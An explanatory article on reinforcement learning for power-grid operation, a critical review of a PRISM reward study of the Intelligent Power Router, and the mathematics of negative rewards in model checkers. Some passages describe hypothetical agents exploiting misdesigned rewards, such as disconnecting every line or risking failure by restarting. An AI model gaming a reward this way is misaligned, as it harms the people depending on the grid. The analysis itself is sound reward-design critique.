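# Reinforcement learning for avoiding failures in critical infrastructure: rewards, reliability and the evidence so far

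## What does a learning agent do when it runs a power grid, and what counts as failure?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, its reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have tried the method on critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without, and mainly on power grids. There the agent monitors the flows of electricity and reroutes them or changes how much power stations produce. Its reward is higher while everyone has power than after a blackout.

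Most of this work concerns transmission grids, the high-voltage networks that carry electricity over long distances. Lines run between substations, where generators and consumers connect to the grid (engineers call consumption "load"). A transmission system operator monitors the grid around the clock from a control room. The French operator, RTE, created Grid2Op, the open-source simulator in which most grid agents train. From 2019 to 2023, RTE also backed a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN).

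### The learning loop on a four-substation grid

A grid small enough to follow by hand shows how the learning works. *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network* (Lerousseau, 2021) uses it to demonstrate the forerunner of Grid2Op. Four substations stand at the corners of a square. The generator at the top left produces 150 megawatts (MW) and the one at the bottom left produces 50 MW. The consumer at the top right takes 50 MW and the one at the bottom right takes 150 MW. Five lines join the substations, one along each side and one across a diagonal, and each can safely carry 100 MW. The top line carries the most, about 83 MW, so its line loading (the flow divided by its safe limit) is about 0.83.

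At each step the agent observes what every generator produces, what every consumer takes, the flow on each line, and how the lines are connected. It then picks an action, which may be to do nothing. The simulator works out the new flows, returns a reward and moves to the next step, with new levels of demand and production. In Lerousseau's run the agent does nothing and receives a reward of about −2.47, from a formula that deducts more as the lines get fuller. Demand at the top right then doubles to 100 MW, and the top-left generator increases its output to 200 MW to meet it. The top line is now over its limit when the agent picks its next action.

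A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward r(s, a) for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. To satisfy this condition, Chen, Qu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems*, advise modellers to put all the necessary known information into the state, even though this makes the model more complex. For example, a line ten minutes into an overload is closer to disconnection than one that has just gone over its limit, so Grid2Op's state includes a counter of how long each line has been overloaded. The agent sees only present demand, and future demand is random from its point of view.

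The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards from the present step t onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An episode is one run of the task, which ends at a set time or at a failure. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) allows γ to equal 1 for tasks that end. A task that goes on indefinitely needs a γ below 1, or the sum of rewards could grow without limit.

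The discount factor γ matters a good deal for an agent that is supposed to prevent blackouts. Suppose each step lasts five minutes. With γ = 0.99, a reward an hour away counts for 89% as much as an immediate one, but a reward a day (288 steps) away counts for less than 6%, so a blackout tomorrow evening hardly affects today's decision. With γ = 0.999, a reward a day away counts for 75%.

### How one overloaded line can black out a grid

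Heat limits how much current a line can carry. Heating rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current produces four times the heat. Hot metal expands, and an overhead line can sag until electricity jumps the gap to the ground. In their introduction to the L2RPN problem, Kelly and colleagues name this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Protective equipment therefore disconnects a line that carries too much current for too long. Disconnecting a line is better than letting it melt, because Lerousseau estimates that replacing a melted high-voltage line takes several weeks and possibly costs several million euros.

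Disconnecting an overloaded line protects it but doesn't reduce demand. Power spreads over all available paths, with more flowing through those with less resistance, so nobody can send it from a chosen generator to a chosen consumer. When a line disconnects, its flow shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) attribute blackouts to such cascades.

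In the four-substation grid, the cascade takes two rounds. First, the overloaded top line disconnects. The top-left generator still produces 200 MW, but only one line, with a limit of 100 MW, remains to carry it away. Three lines are now overloaded, so they disconnect too, and the whole grid loses power. The agent would have prevented this by splitting the top-right substation into two separate nodes, so that the consumer there draws directly on the top-left substation. This single action redistributes the flows and removes the overload.

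A topology action reroutes power by switching a line or changing connections inside a substation. The other main tool is redispatch, which changes how much individual generators produce to relieve the network. Kelly and colleagues rank an operator's remedies from cheapest to most expensive: switching lines, splitting or joining nodes at a substation, redispatch, and disconnecting consumers. Topology actions cost almost nothing because they need only a remote switch, whereas redispatch overrides a schedule the market has already set, and somebody has to pay for that. Topology actions may still have a hidden cost, since *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, mentions a debate about how often equipment can switch without wearing out.

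Operators act before an overload happens by following N-1 security, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single component. The small grid breaks this rule in its first state. Every line is within its limit, but if lightning took out the top line, all 150 MW from the top-left generator would have to flow through one 100 MW line. To check the rule, operators simulate the grid repeatedly, each time with one component missing. The French grid has about 10,000 lines and 3,000 generators, so a full check takes a lot of computation, and Lerousseau left it out of the game for that reason.

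### The rules of Grid2Op

Each step in Grid2Op represents five minutes. An episode lasts a day (288 steps) in a teaching notebook from Grid2Op (2020), a week (2,016 steps) in the competition that Marot and colleagues describe, and a month in *RL2Grid*. According to Grid2Op's documentation, the simulator starts each step by taking in the agent's action. It then reads the next levels of demand and production, sets the generators and solves the equations for the flows. If any line has to disconnect, the simulator removes it and solves the equations again, repeating this until no more lines disconnect, so a whole cascade can happen between two of the agent's decisions.

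The agent has less time to respond when a line is far above its limit. Under the defaults in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a line disconnects after two steps above its limit; *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) gives 15 minutes as an example. A line far above its limit disconnects immediately. Users can set this second threshold, and the documentation uses twice the limit as an example. In Lerousseau's version, every overloaded line disconnects immediately. Under Grid2Op's rules, the small grid's top line would hold for a couple of steps, long enough for the agent to split the substation. If the agent didn't do so in time, the last line from the top-left generator would carry 200 MW, twice its limit, and would disconnect immediately.

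By default, the agent may reconfigure only one substation and switch only one line per step, and a line that the protections have disconnected stays out for ten steps. Environments can add cooldown times, during which the agent may not act on the same line or substation again. If an action breaks the rules, the simulator replaces it with no action. Some of these limits exist because frequent switching could damage equipment. According to the notebook, the limit of one line per step exists because people run the grid today, they are poor at multitasking, and too much is at stake to risk mistakes.

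A real control room must keep voltage within about 10% of its nominal level and match generation to load at every moment. If generation and load don't match, the frequency drifts, and a deviation of roughly 2 hertz would probably bring down the entire grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that in the L2RPN setting the simulator handles both duties, not the agent. For example, when the notebook's user requests 7 MW more from one generator, the simulator lowers two others by 1.75 and 5.25 MW. It also enforces the generators' physical limits. A request for a further 10 MW brings the total change to 15.6 MW instead of 17, because that generator's output can rise by no more than 10 MW per step. Good results in Grid2Op are therefore evidence about managing line flows, which is only one part of running a grid.

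An episode ends early, in "game over", when a load or generator is disconnected, the network splits into separate parts, or the flow equations have no solution. In one of Grid2Op's introductory examples, four overloaded lines disconnect and a consumer loses its supply, which ends the run. Without this rule, some rewards that look sensible would encourage harmful policies. The notebook's exercise rewards spare capacity on the lines, and a disconnected line counts as having all its capacity spare, so the best policy would be to disconnect everything. With the rule, that policy ends the episode on the first step and earns nothing afterwards.

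### Normal, degraded and failed states

A reward has to rank at least three kinds of grid state: normal, degraded and failed. In normal operation, everyone has power and every line is within its limit, and by the operators' standard this would remain true after the loss of any one component. In degraded operation, the grid still delivers its service, but a line is overloaded, for example, or a line is out and the next loss would start a cascade. The equivalent for a single device is a fault, a state in which the device still runs but does not work as specified. In a failure state, such as a blackout, the system no longer delivers its service.

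An agent can make the most difference in degraded states. When the small grid's top line is overloaded, everyone still has power, but one action leads back to safe operation and inaction leads to a blackout. If the reward penalizes only the blackout, the agent has to work out from many failed episodes which earlier decisions caused it, a difficulty machine-learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. Penalizing the overload as well gives the agent an earlier signal, but someone then has to decide how bad an overload is compared with a blackout.

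The boundaries are partly a matter of choice. Grid2Op's basic rules require only that the grid be safe in its current state, which van der Sar and colleagues call an N-0 setting. An operator who works to N-1 security would class many of the same states as degraded. Some L2RPN competitions narrowed this gap with an "opponent", a program that disconnects lines without warning. Grid2Op is stricter than real life about what counts as failure. The loss of one consumer ends the episode just as a total blackout does, while a real operator may disconnect some consumers on purpose as a last resort. Since version 1.11.0, users have been able to turn on an option that lets an episode continue after the agent disconnects a load or generator, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*.

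### Why operators look to learning

Control rooms already have software for simulation and optimisation, but the number of possible topologies makes the problem hard. Marchesini and colleagues count 55 possible reconfigurations at a substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer. The number grows exponentially with the elements at the substation, and a single substation on a larger grid can have more than 65,000. The 2020 competition gave agents over 70,000 discrete actions at each step, so two steps in a row allow almost five billion combinations. As of 2025, Marchesini and colleagues knew of no tractable way to find the best topology for a large grid. Operators fall back on experience because many existing methods, according to van der Sar and colleagues, are slow, simplify the physics, cover only a few substations or deal with one moment at a time.

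Experience becomes a less reliable guide as renewable energy changes how the grid behaves. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and much of it comes from places far from the cities that use it. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that energy consumption in the Netherlands will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40%. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) also lists volatile demand, climate change and market prices as sources of uncertainty.

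A reinforcement learning agent does most of its computing in advance, by practising on simulated episodes, so its trained policy can propose an action quickly. Training on the live grid would be too dangerous. Copying human operators is also difficult because, as Lerousseau explains, RTE has records of what its dispatchers did but not why.

A probabilistic model checker is software that takes a complete model, with all the states, transition probabilities and rewards, and computes the probability of a failure or the expected reward, either exactly or within bounds. Reinforcement learning, as Chen and colleagues define it, is for cases where the model is unknown, so the agent has to learn from its episodes. A good record in those episodes does not prove how often the agent's policy will fail.

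## What did rewarding normal operation show for a single smart-grid device?

Rivera Torres, Gershenson García and Kanaan Izquierdo (2021) tried to combine reinforcement learning and model checking in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Boolean Networks Models of Smart Grid Devices*, which models a single device, the Intelligent Power Router, instead of a whole grid. They assigned a reward to the device's normal operation and used a model checker to add up the rewards over a year. The journal *Complexity* published a version in 2022. Their abstract describes the model as equivalent to the standard reinforcement learning cycle and suggests that the rewards can help guide the device away from faults and failures. But the calculation only estimates how many hours a year the device spends in each operating mode. No agent learned from the rewards, and there was no run without the method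 for comparison.

### The device and its twelve states

The Intelligent Power Router was inspired by the routers that direct internet traffic. Each one controls breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect circuits, and exchanges messages with its neighbours. If a power source fails, the routers are meant to reroute power among themselves and disconnect low-priority consumers so that places such as hospitals keep their supply. Irizarry-Rivera, Rodriguez-Martinez and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligent power routers*, proposed the device to spread control across the network instead of concentrating it in one place. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research sponsored the project with $499,849, according to *Intelligent Power Routers for Distributed Coordination in Electric Energy Processing Networks*, a grant record from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez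 (UPRM).

*Risk assessment of an electric power system using intelligent power routers* (Torres Ortolaza, 2005) aimed to determine both the reliability of the router and its effect on the reliability of a power system. Rivera Torres and colleagues modelled one router without a grid, so a failure in their results means that the device has failed, not that anyone has lost power.

The router has four parts: software, a data router for communication, a main breaker and a spare breaker. The model marks each part 0 if it works and 1 if it doesn't, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible states. States that differ only in which breaker has failed are equivalent, so merging them leaves 12.

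Rivera Torres and colleagues use reliabilities (the probability that a part keeps working) of 0.9933 for a breaker, 0.9009 for the data router and 0.99 for the software. The device needs its software, its data router and at least one breaker. If all three figures cover a year, a device with one breaker has a reliability of 0.9933 × 0.9009 × 0.99, or about 0.886. A spare breaker raises this only to about 0.892, because the data router is the least reliable part. Adding a spare data router as well would raise it to about 0.98. Rivera Torres and colleagues nevertheless describe a redundant path to the breaker as the only way to make the device more reliable.

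They sort the 12 states into four modes by what the device does with and without a signal to switch its breakers. In normal operation, it switches when it should and only then. In one type of fault, it responds to the signal but may also switch needlessly. In the other, it does not respond and may also switch needlessly. The fourth mode is catastrophic failure.

Expert judgement determined which states counted as faults and which as failures, and some of the choices are debatable. A device that ignores a signal to switch is no longer doing its main job, yet it counts as faulty, not failed. Normal operation includes only the state in which all four parts work, so a device that has lost one breaker but still has a working spare does not qualify.

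### A network of rules picked at random

The model of the device is a probabilistic Boolean network, a kind of model from genetics. In 1969 Stuart Kauffman represented genes as switches that are either on or off. Each gene has a logical rule that determines its next state from the current states of the genes that influence it. With fixed rules, the network eventually settles into an attractor, which is either a single state or a repeating cycle of states. Ilya Shmulevich, Edward Dougherty and others introduced the probabilistic version in 2002. In this version, a gene can have several rules, and chance determines which one applies at each step.

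The definition in *KGBN*, a paper on models of gene regulation, requires the probabilities of a gene's rules to add up to 1. The whole network is then a Markov chain, which is like an MDP but has no actions to choose.

In the power router's network, the four parts take the place of genes. The software has one rule, which keeps it in its present state. The data router and the two breakers each have two rules:

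- With probability 0.9611, the part's next state is (software AND part), which equals 1 only if both are 1 now.
- With probability 0.0389, the part's next state is (software OR part), which equals 1 if at least one of them is 1 now.

Three parts with two rules each give eight possible combinations. The most likely one, in which the AND rule applies to all three, comes up about 89% of the time.

These rules have a gap: a healthy device that followed only them would stay healthy forever. If all four parts start at 0, they all still work at the next step and every later one, whichever rules apply, because 0 AND 0 and 0 OR 0 both equal 0.

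If the data router breaks while the software still works, under the AND rule it has a 96% chance of being repaired at the next step. Each step is one hour, so the average outage would last just over an hour. Broken software is much worse because it never recovers, and neither does any other part that breaks after it. Each part that still works has a 3.89% chance of breaking every hour, so the entire device would be broken after about 47 hours on average.

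The first fault therefore has to come from outside these rules. Rivera Torres and colleagues built the model in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, with a separate module for the device's environment. That module must introduce the faults. It must also account for the differences between the parts, since the data router is about 15 times as likely as a breaker to fail within a year but has the same rules and probabilities. The one-year results depend on how often the environment module breaks each part, which the published rules do not specify.

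### A year of rewards

A reward structure in PRISM is a named assignment of numbers to states or transitions. PRISM's manual page *Costs and rewards* presents these numbers as a way to compute quantities such as expected time or energy consumption, although the word "reward" suggests learning. The numbers can also represent costs.

The first experiment gave a reward of 5 for each hour of normal operation, 1 for each hour in either type of fault, and 0 for each hour of failure. Failure carried no penalty because PRISM does not accept negative rewards. The maximum expected total reward over a year was 42,909. Rivera Torres and colleagues then gave each mode its own reward structure, in which that mode earned 1 per hour and the others earned nothing.

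| Mode | States (of 12) | Reward per hour in the combined run | Hours per year when rewarded alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1 | 5 | 8,620 |
| Fault: obeys signals but may switch needlessly | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Fault: does not respond to signals | 7 | 1 | 42 |
| Failure | 3 | 0 | 78 |

The single-mode rewards have a simple interpretation. When a mode earns 1 per hour, the total reward is the number of hours spent in it. Over T hours, its expected value is

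E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T,

where pₜ is the probability that the device is in that mode during hour t. A reward structure thus turns a reliability model into a count of expected hours. This is the study's most solid result, and it is useful in practice. An engineer who knows what an hour of failure costs can multiply it by 78, or change the reliability of one part and run the calculation again.

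In these results the device works normally for 8,620 hours of the year (98.4%) and is in failure for 0.9% of it. The reported hours of normal operation lie between two rough estimates based on the parts' reliabilities. If parts fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, all four should be working for about 8,220 hours. If the data router and the breakers recover as quickly as the published rules imply, and only software failures last, the figure is about 8,720 hours.

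Rivera Torres and colleagues also interpret the low reward for normal operation in the first hours of their graphs as a sign of the early failures of new equipment. This is weak evidence, because the reward is a running total, which would start from zero even for a device that never failed.

### The totals do not agree

The device is always in one of the four modes, so the hours should add up to 8,760, the number in a year, but they add up to 8,746. Rounding four numbers can't account for the 14 missing hours, though a run that ended slightly early could.

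The combined reward has a larger discrepancy. At 5 per hour, 8,620 hours of normal operation are worth 43,100, and the 48 hours of faults bring the total to 43,148. The device can reach this total, so the maximum must be at least as high, but the reported maximum is 42,909, which is 239 lower. At 5 per hour, 42,909 allows at most 8,581 hours of normal operation, so the combined run and the single-mode runs cannot have used the same model over the same period.

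Part of the uncertainty comes from the queries. For the combined reward, Rivera Torres and colleagues asked PRISM for a maximum ("Rmax"), which makes sense for an MDP, where different choices lead to different totals. For normal operation alone they used a plain "R", which PRISM's *Reward-based properties* illustrates with Markov chains, but they still call the results maximums. The discrepancies remain under either interpretation. If there were no choices, the hours would have to add up to exactly one year. If each figure were the maximum for its own mode, with choices made to favour that mode, the hours would have to add up to at least a year.

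The discrepancy in the total is only about 0.6%, and the device works normally about 98% of the time on any of these figures. The discrepancy matters more for failures, because the roughly 38 hours of normal operation in dispute equal about half of the 78 hours that the device supposedly spends in failure.

### Why this is not yet learning

In a reinforcement learning problem, a power router would choose between actions such as switching a breaker or disconnecting a consumer. But Rivera Torres and colleagues write that "the actions of the model correspond to the different states". Failure is therefore one of the actions, although it is not something a device chooses. The model leaves out the actions that a real power router can take.

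The study also involves no training. PRISM computes an expected total from a finished model whose rules and probabilities stay the same, so changing the reward changes what PRISM counts but not how the device behaves. The paper gives the example of rewarding a type of fault instead of normal operation, which would produce the graph for that fault, ending at 6 hours. An agent trained on that reward would look for ways to stay in the fault as long as possible.

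For the same reason, the 8,620 hours can't be called an improvement without a second figure from the same device, exposed to the same faults but run without the method. *Formal reliability analyses of power line communication network-based control in smart grid* uses PRISM in a similar way, to find the probability that a grid's system for isolating faults and restoring supply will succeed or fail. The term "reliability analysis" in its title would also suit the power router calculation.

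Rivera Torres and colleagues define learning more broadly, counting a system's adaptation to change as learning in a basic sense, including the way a network settles into its attractors. The model learns by that definition, but it would learn in exactly the same way without rewards. They acknowledge in their conclusion that they have modelled only the basic cycle, and they leave methods such as Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the return of each action from experience, for future work.

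The choice of 5, 1 and 0 would start to matter if an agent learned from these rewards. For example, suppose a faulty power router could restart itself, which would return it to normal operation with probability p and otherwise make it fail. If the outcomes last equally long, restarting has an expected reward of 5p per hour, while staying in the fault has a reward of 1. The agent would therefore restart whenever p exceeded 0.2, even if the risk of failure was almost 80%. An operator might well prefer the device to keep running with a fault until a technician arrives.

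### What came afterwards

In *Fault Detection and Isolation in Smart-Grid Networks of Intelligent Power Routers*, Rivera Torres, Gershenson García and colleagues (2023) moved from one device to a small test grid with nine buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. They aimed to diagnose faults, which means detecting and locating them.

The group's next model of that grid, *A Learning Probabilistic Boolean Network Model of a Smart Grid* (2024), added learning. The user specifies the pattern of working and broken devices that the network should produce. The program makes a rule slightly more likely to be used when it gives the right output for a device, and less likely when it gives a wrong one. In the main experiments, the basic adjustment was 0.01. Nine devices have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and the network had to learn to output the same pattern it was given, so that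 a healthy grid would stay healthy. It usually succeeded, though with one set of unequal starting probabilities it apparently failed to reach the highest accuracy target in three out of four cases.

This work includes the comparison that the study of the single device lacked. Without learning, the maximum probability of a fault or failure reached 100% after 638 hours. With learning, it peaked at 20% during the year, first reaching that level after 5,060 hours. This large improvement took place inside the model. The rule probabilities describe how devices break and recover, and changing them in a program does not repair a breaker. The work treats the learned behaviour as equivalent to predictive maintenance, in which technicians intervene when a device's condition calls for it. The 20% is therefore an estimate of what prompt and successful repairs could achieve. It does not account for how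 many repairs that would take or what they would cost.

*A Learning Probabilistic Boolean Network Model of a Manufacturing Process* (Rivera Torres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to a production line with a welding station and two machines that load and unload parts. As in the power router study, the model received a reward of 1 each time the simulation reached normal operation. The model with learning earned more than the one without, but the paper shows the difference only in a graph. The network again learned from the target pattern rather than from the reward, which served only as a measurement.

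Both of these later models ran in PRISM, whose limited capacity was reported as a major obstacle in both cases. The number of states grows very quickly as parts are added. If nine power routers have four parts each, and each part can be in one of two conditions, there are 2³⁶ combined states, or about 69 billion.

A probabilistic Boolean network later learned from rewards, though not on a power grid. *Learning in Probabilistic Boolean Networks via Structural Policy Gradients* (Rivera Torres, 2025) used one as the agent's policy and adjusted the probabilities of its logical rules to increase the return. In one test, the agent moved along a row of nine positions and earned +1 at the right end and −1 at the left. In the other, it balanced a pole on a cart. The Boolean network did as well as a conventional neural network on the row. The neural network had a slightly higher average return on the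 cart, but the difference was too uncertain to show which was better.

The article's results on another task, sorting examples into two classes, are a reason for caution. In one table, the logical network is about 4 percentage points less accurate than the neural network. In another, it is 42 points less accurate, at 51%, which is hardly better than guessing.

The network can also remain the model of the system while a separate agent acts on it. Adding a choice of interventions turns the Markov chain into an MDP, so the agent can learn which intervention to make in each state. *A PBN-RL-XAI Framework for Discovering a "Hit-and-Run" Therapeutic Strategy in Melanoma* (2025) does this for 12 genes involved in resistance to cancer immunotherapy. The agent trains with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. A power router version would need a similar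 list of interventions, such as switching to the spare breaker or requesting a repair, and the probability that each one succeeds.

Other researchers have applied reinforcement learning directly to the problem the power router was meant to solve. *Real-time outage management in active distribution networks using reinforcement learning over graphs* (Jacob, Paul and colleagues, 2024) deals with outages in distribution networks, the lower-voltage grids that deliver electricity to homes and businesses.

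## Why do some tools reject negative rewards, and what can be done instead?

Rivera Torres and colleagues gave failure no penalty because, they wrote, all rewards in PRISM have to be positive. PRISM also accepts rewards of zero, and they could have penalized failure by adding the same number to every reward, making it large enough that none was negative. This doesn't change which policy is best when every run lasts equally long, as in the router study's one-year calculation, but it can reverse the ranking of policies when some runs end sooner than others.

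### PRISM's rule and its history

Under the rule in the current manual of PRISM, rewards must be non-negative for every type of reward query except the instantaneous one. Zero is allowed. The main types of query are:

- **Cumulative:** the sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. The router study used this type.
- **Reachability:** the sum until the system first enters a chosen target state, however long that takes.
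- **Total:** the sum over an endless run.
- **Steady-state:** the long-run average.
- **Instantaneous:** the reward at one moment, such as hour 100.

An instantaneous query reads a single number, so a negative value causes no problem. The rule against negative rewards rarely affects people who use PRISM to calculate time, energy consumption or lost messages, because none of these can be negative. It becomes a problem when a model contains both gains and losses.

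A user with such a model described the problem on PRISM's forum in *MDP with positive and negative rewards* (2014). Some actions in the user's MDP increased a measure of utility and others reduced it, so PRISM did not compute the maximum and gave the error "Reward structure item contains negative rewards". Another user suggested rescaling the rewards to a range such as 0 to 1. Gethin Norman, one of PRISM's developers, objected that mixed signs make the problem harder and that it can't simply be reduced to the non-negative case.

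Three years later, Mark (2017), in *Negative reward*, asked about a model of heating and cooling. Dave Parker, another of the developers, replied that PRISM could sum rewards that were all negative, but not a mix of positive and negative ones. Parker thought that supporting mixed rewards was possible for Markov chains, but did not know a good general algorithm for MDPs. The next day Joachim Klein posted a trial version of PRISM that accepted mixed rewards in Markov chains. When asked about it in 2022, Parker recalled that Klein's code covered only Markov chains, and added that mixed rewards over an unlimited time are harder to handle in MDPs. The current manual makes no exception for Markov chains.

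Susu (2010) asked for discounted rewards in *Discounted rewards and infinite time horizon in PRISM*, and Parker answered that PRISM did not have them. Version 4.11, released on 9 October 2026, added them for Markov chains and MDPs. Discounting keeps totals finite even when some rewards are positive and others negative. With rewards between −10 and +1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total always lies between −1,000 and 100. But according to the manual, PRISM still requires non-negative rewards for discounted sums.

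Other tools are less clear about whether they accept negative rewards. Storm, a model checker that can read PRISM's modelling language, gained discounting in version 1.11.0 (Storm, 2025), about a year before PRISM did. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the program, defines rewards as non-negative, but that definition doesn't specify what happens if a user enters a negative number.

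UPPAAL Stratego learns a policy that minimises or maximises the expected value of an expression within a time limit. UPPAAL's documentation for these queries sets no rule about the sign of the expression. In an example from Aalborg University, the distance between two cars shrinks whenever the rear car is faster, so a tracked quantity can decrease. But the cost in that example is the distance added up over time, so the example does not show whether a cost can be negative. Anyone who needs both positive and negative values in Storm or Stratego should first test them on a model small enough to solve by hand.

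### Why mixed signs cause trouble

A common way to compute an expected total is value iteration. It starts by giving every state a value of 0 and then updates all the values in rounds:

xₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) xₙ(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. After n rounds, xₙ(s) is the highest expected total an agent can collect in n steps from state s. Suppose a device earns 1 for every hour of work, and after each hour there is a 10% chance that its owner retires it. The first round gives 1, the second gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the third gives 2.71. The values keep rising towards the correct answer, 10.

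If no reward is negative, an extra step can never reduce the total, so the values either level off or grow without limit, and the program can approach the answer from below. The answer satisfies Bellman's equations, which are the update rule above with the same x on both sides and can have more than one solution. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Total Expected Rewards in Markov Decision Processes as Least Fixed Points*, note that for several classes of MDP the expected reward is known to be the least solution, which is the one that iteration from below finds.

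A loop of two states can break this method. Suppose a device earns +1 when it moves from state A to state B, and −1 when it moves back. Starting from A, its rewards are +1, −1, +1 and so on, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Value iteration also alternates, giving A a value of 1, then 0, then 1 again. The equations only require A's value to be 1 higher than B's, so the pairs (1, 0), (101, 100) and (−99, −100) all satisfy them, and there is no least solution. Adding up the gains and losses separately gives infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

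When rewards are random, there may be no best policy even if the average reward is 0. For example, a device might earn +1 or −1 each hour with equal probability, and the agent might be free to retire it at any time. The running total will eventually reach any level if the agent waits long enough, so an agent that retires the device at a total of 100 has an expected total of 100. Waiting for 1,000 is better still, and there is always a higher total to wait for. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of behaviour "gambling". Its version of the problem shows that the agent may also need unlimited memory, because it has to track a running total that can fall to any depth before it recovers.

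None of this applies to a sum over a fixed number of steps, because the calculation then runs for a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the values would ever settle. In the forum thread that Susu started, Parker confirmed in 2022 that PRISM's code for these sums runs a set number of rounds and does not check for convergence. PRISM's rule is therefore stricter than is mathematically necessary for the router study's type of query.

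### What can be computed with mixed signs

Parker's doubts about MDPs reflected the state of the theory in 2017. A year later, Baier and colleagues published a polynomial-time algorithm for an important case, the stochastic shortest path problem. The algorithm's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The problem is to minimise the expected total reward until the system reaches a goal, considering only policies that reach the goal with probability 1. Multiplying all the rewards by −1 turns the task into maximisation.

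Researchers could already solve this problem under certain conditions. It was enough, for example, that all the rewards had the same sign, or that every policy was certain to reach the goal. A device that is bound to be retired sooner or later meets the second condition, so mixed rewards cause no fundamental difficulty there. Baier and colleagues removed the conditions, for any finite MDP with whole-number rewards. In the version that maximises the total, their method has three stages:

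1. It searches for parts of the model in which the agent can remain until its total has passed any level, as in the gambling example. If it finds one, there is no finite maximum.
2. It rewrites the parts in which every loop adds up to exactly 0. In the loop between A and B, it would remove the step from A to B. If B had an exit worth 5, the agent could now take that exit directly from A for 6, which is what it would have earned by going through B. The loop is gone, but every way out has the same total as before.
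3. It solves the remaining equations, which now have a single solution, by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

PRISM's rule against negative rewards is therefore not mathematically necessary, even for reachability queries in MDPs, but supporting mixed signs would require other changes besides removing the error message.

The algorithm finds the best average, but other questions about mixed rewards are much harder. One such question is whether some policy is certain to reach one of several targets with at least a required total reward. Baier and colleagues proved that this is at least as hard as solving mean-payoff games, in which two players compete over a long-run average. No polynomial-time algorithm for those games was known in 2018. If all rewards are non-negative, an algorithm can answer the same question in polynomial time.

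An operator might also ask how likely the total is to fall below some limit, or how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are on average. In *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, Piribauer and Baier (2024) linked both questions to the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether a sequence ever becomes negative when each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones. The Fibonacci sequence is of this kind, since each term is the sum of the previous two. In 2024, after decades of effort, nobody had a method that worked for every such sequence. A general algorithm for either of the operator's questions would also solve the Positivity problem. With non-negative rewards, known algorithms can answer both questions, though slowly, in exponential time.

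These results concern totals with no time limit. Over a fixed number of steps, only finitely many totals are possible, so a program can in principle work through them all, although this may take too long for a large model.

### When adding a constant is harmless

Suppose that every run has exactly T steps and that we add a constant k to every reward. The expected return of any policy π becomes

E_π[(r₁ + k) + … + (r_T + k)] = E_π[r₁ + … + r_T] + kT.

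The extra amount, kT, does not depend on the policy. Every policy gains equally, so their ranking stays the same.

If we want to give the power router +1 for an hour of normal operation, −1 for an hour in a fault and −10 for an hour of failure, we can add 10 to each reward to make all three acceptable to PRISM. Alternatively, we can subtract each reward from 1 and minimise the result as a cost.

| Mode | Intended reward | After adding 10 | As a cost |
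|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | +1 | 11 | 0 |
| Fault | −1 | 9 | 2 |
| Failure | −10 | 0 | 11 |

The earlier example of a faulty router whose restart succeeds with probability p shows that the shift does not affect decisions. With the intended rewards, restarting is worth p − 10(1 − p) per hour and staying in the fault is worth −1, so the agent should restart if p is above 9/11, or about 82%. With the shifted rewards, it compares 11p with 9, which gives the same threshold.

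Under the study's own rewards of 5, 1 and 0, the threshold was only 20%. The threshold depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, not on whether any are negative. Subtracting 2 from each reward gives +3, −1 and −2, which includes two penalties but leaves the threshold at 20%. In the study's scheme, the reward falls by 4 from normal operation to a fault and by only 1 from a fault to failure. In the scheme with −10, it falls by 2 and then by 9.

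Shifting the rewards would have been harmless in the router study because its query added up rewards over a fixed number of hours. Rivera Torres and colleagues could have used rewards of 11, 9 and 0 in PRISM and then subtracted 10 from the total for every hour. They could also have calculated the total by hand from the hours they reported for each mode: 8,620 − 48 − 10 × 78 = 7,792.

After the shift, an hour of failure earns 0, but so does any hour that the reward structure overlooks, because PRISM gives no reward to a state that matches none of the structure's conditions. The study's reported hours fall 14 short of a full year. Subtracting 10 from the shifted total for each of the year's 8,760 hours therefore gives 7,652 instead of 7,792, as if the device had spent the missing 14 hours in failure.

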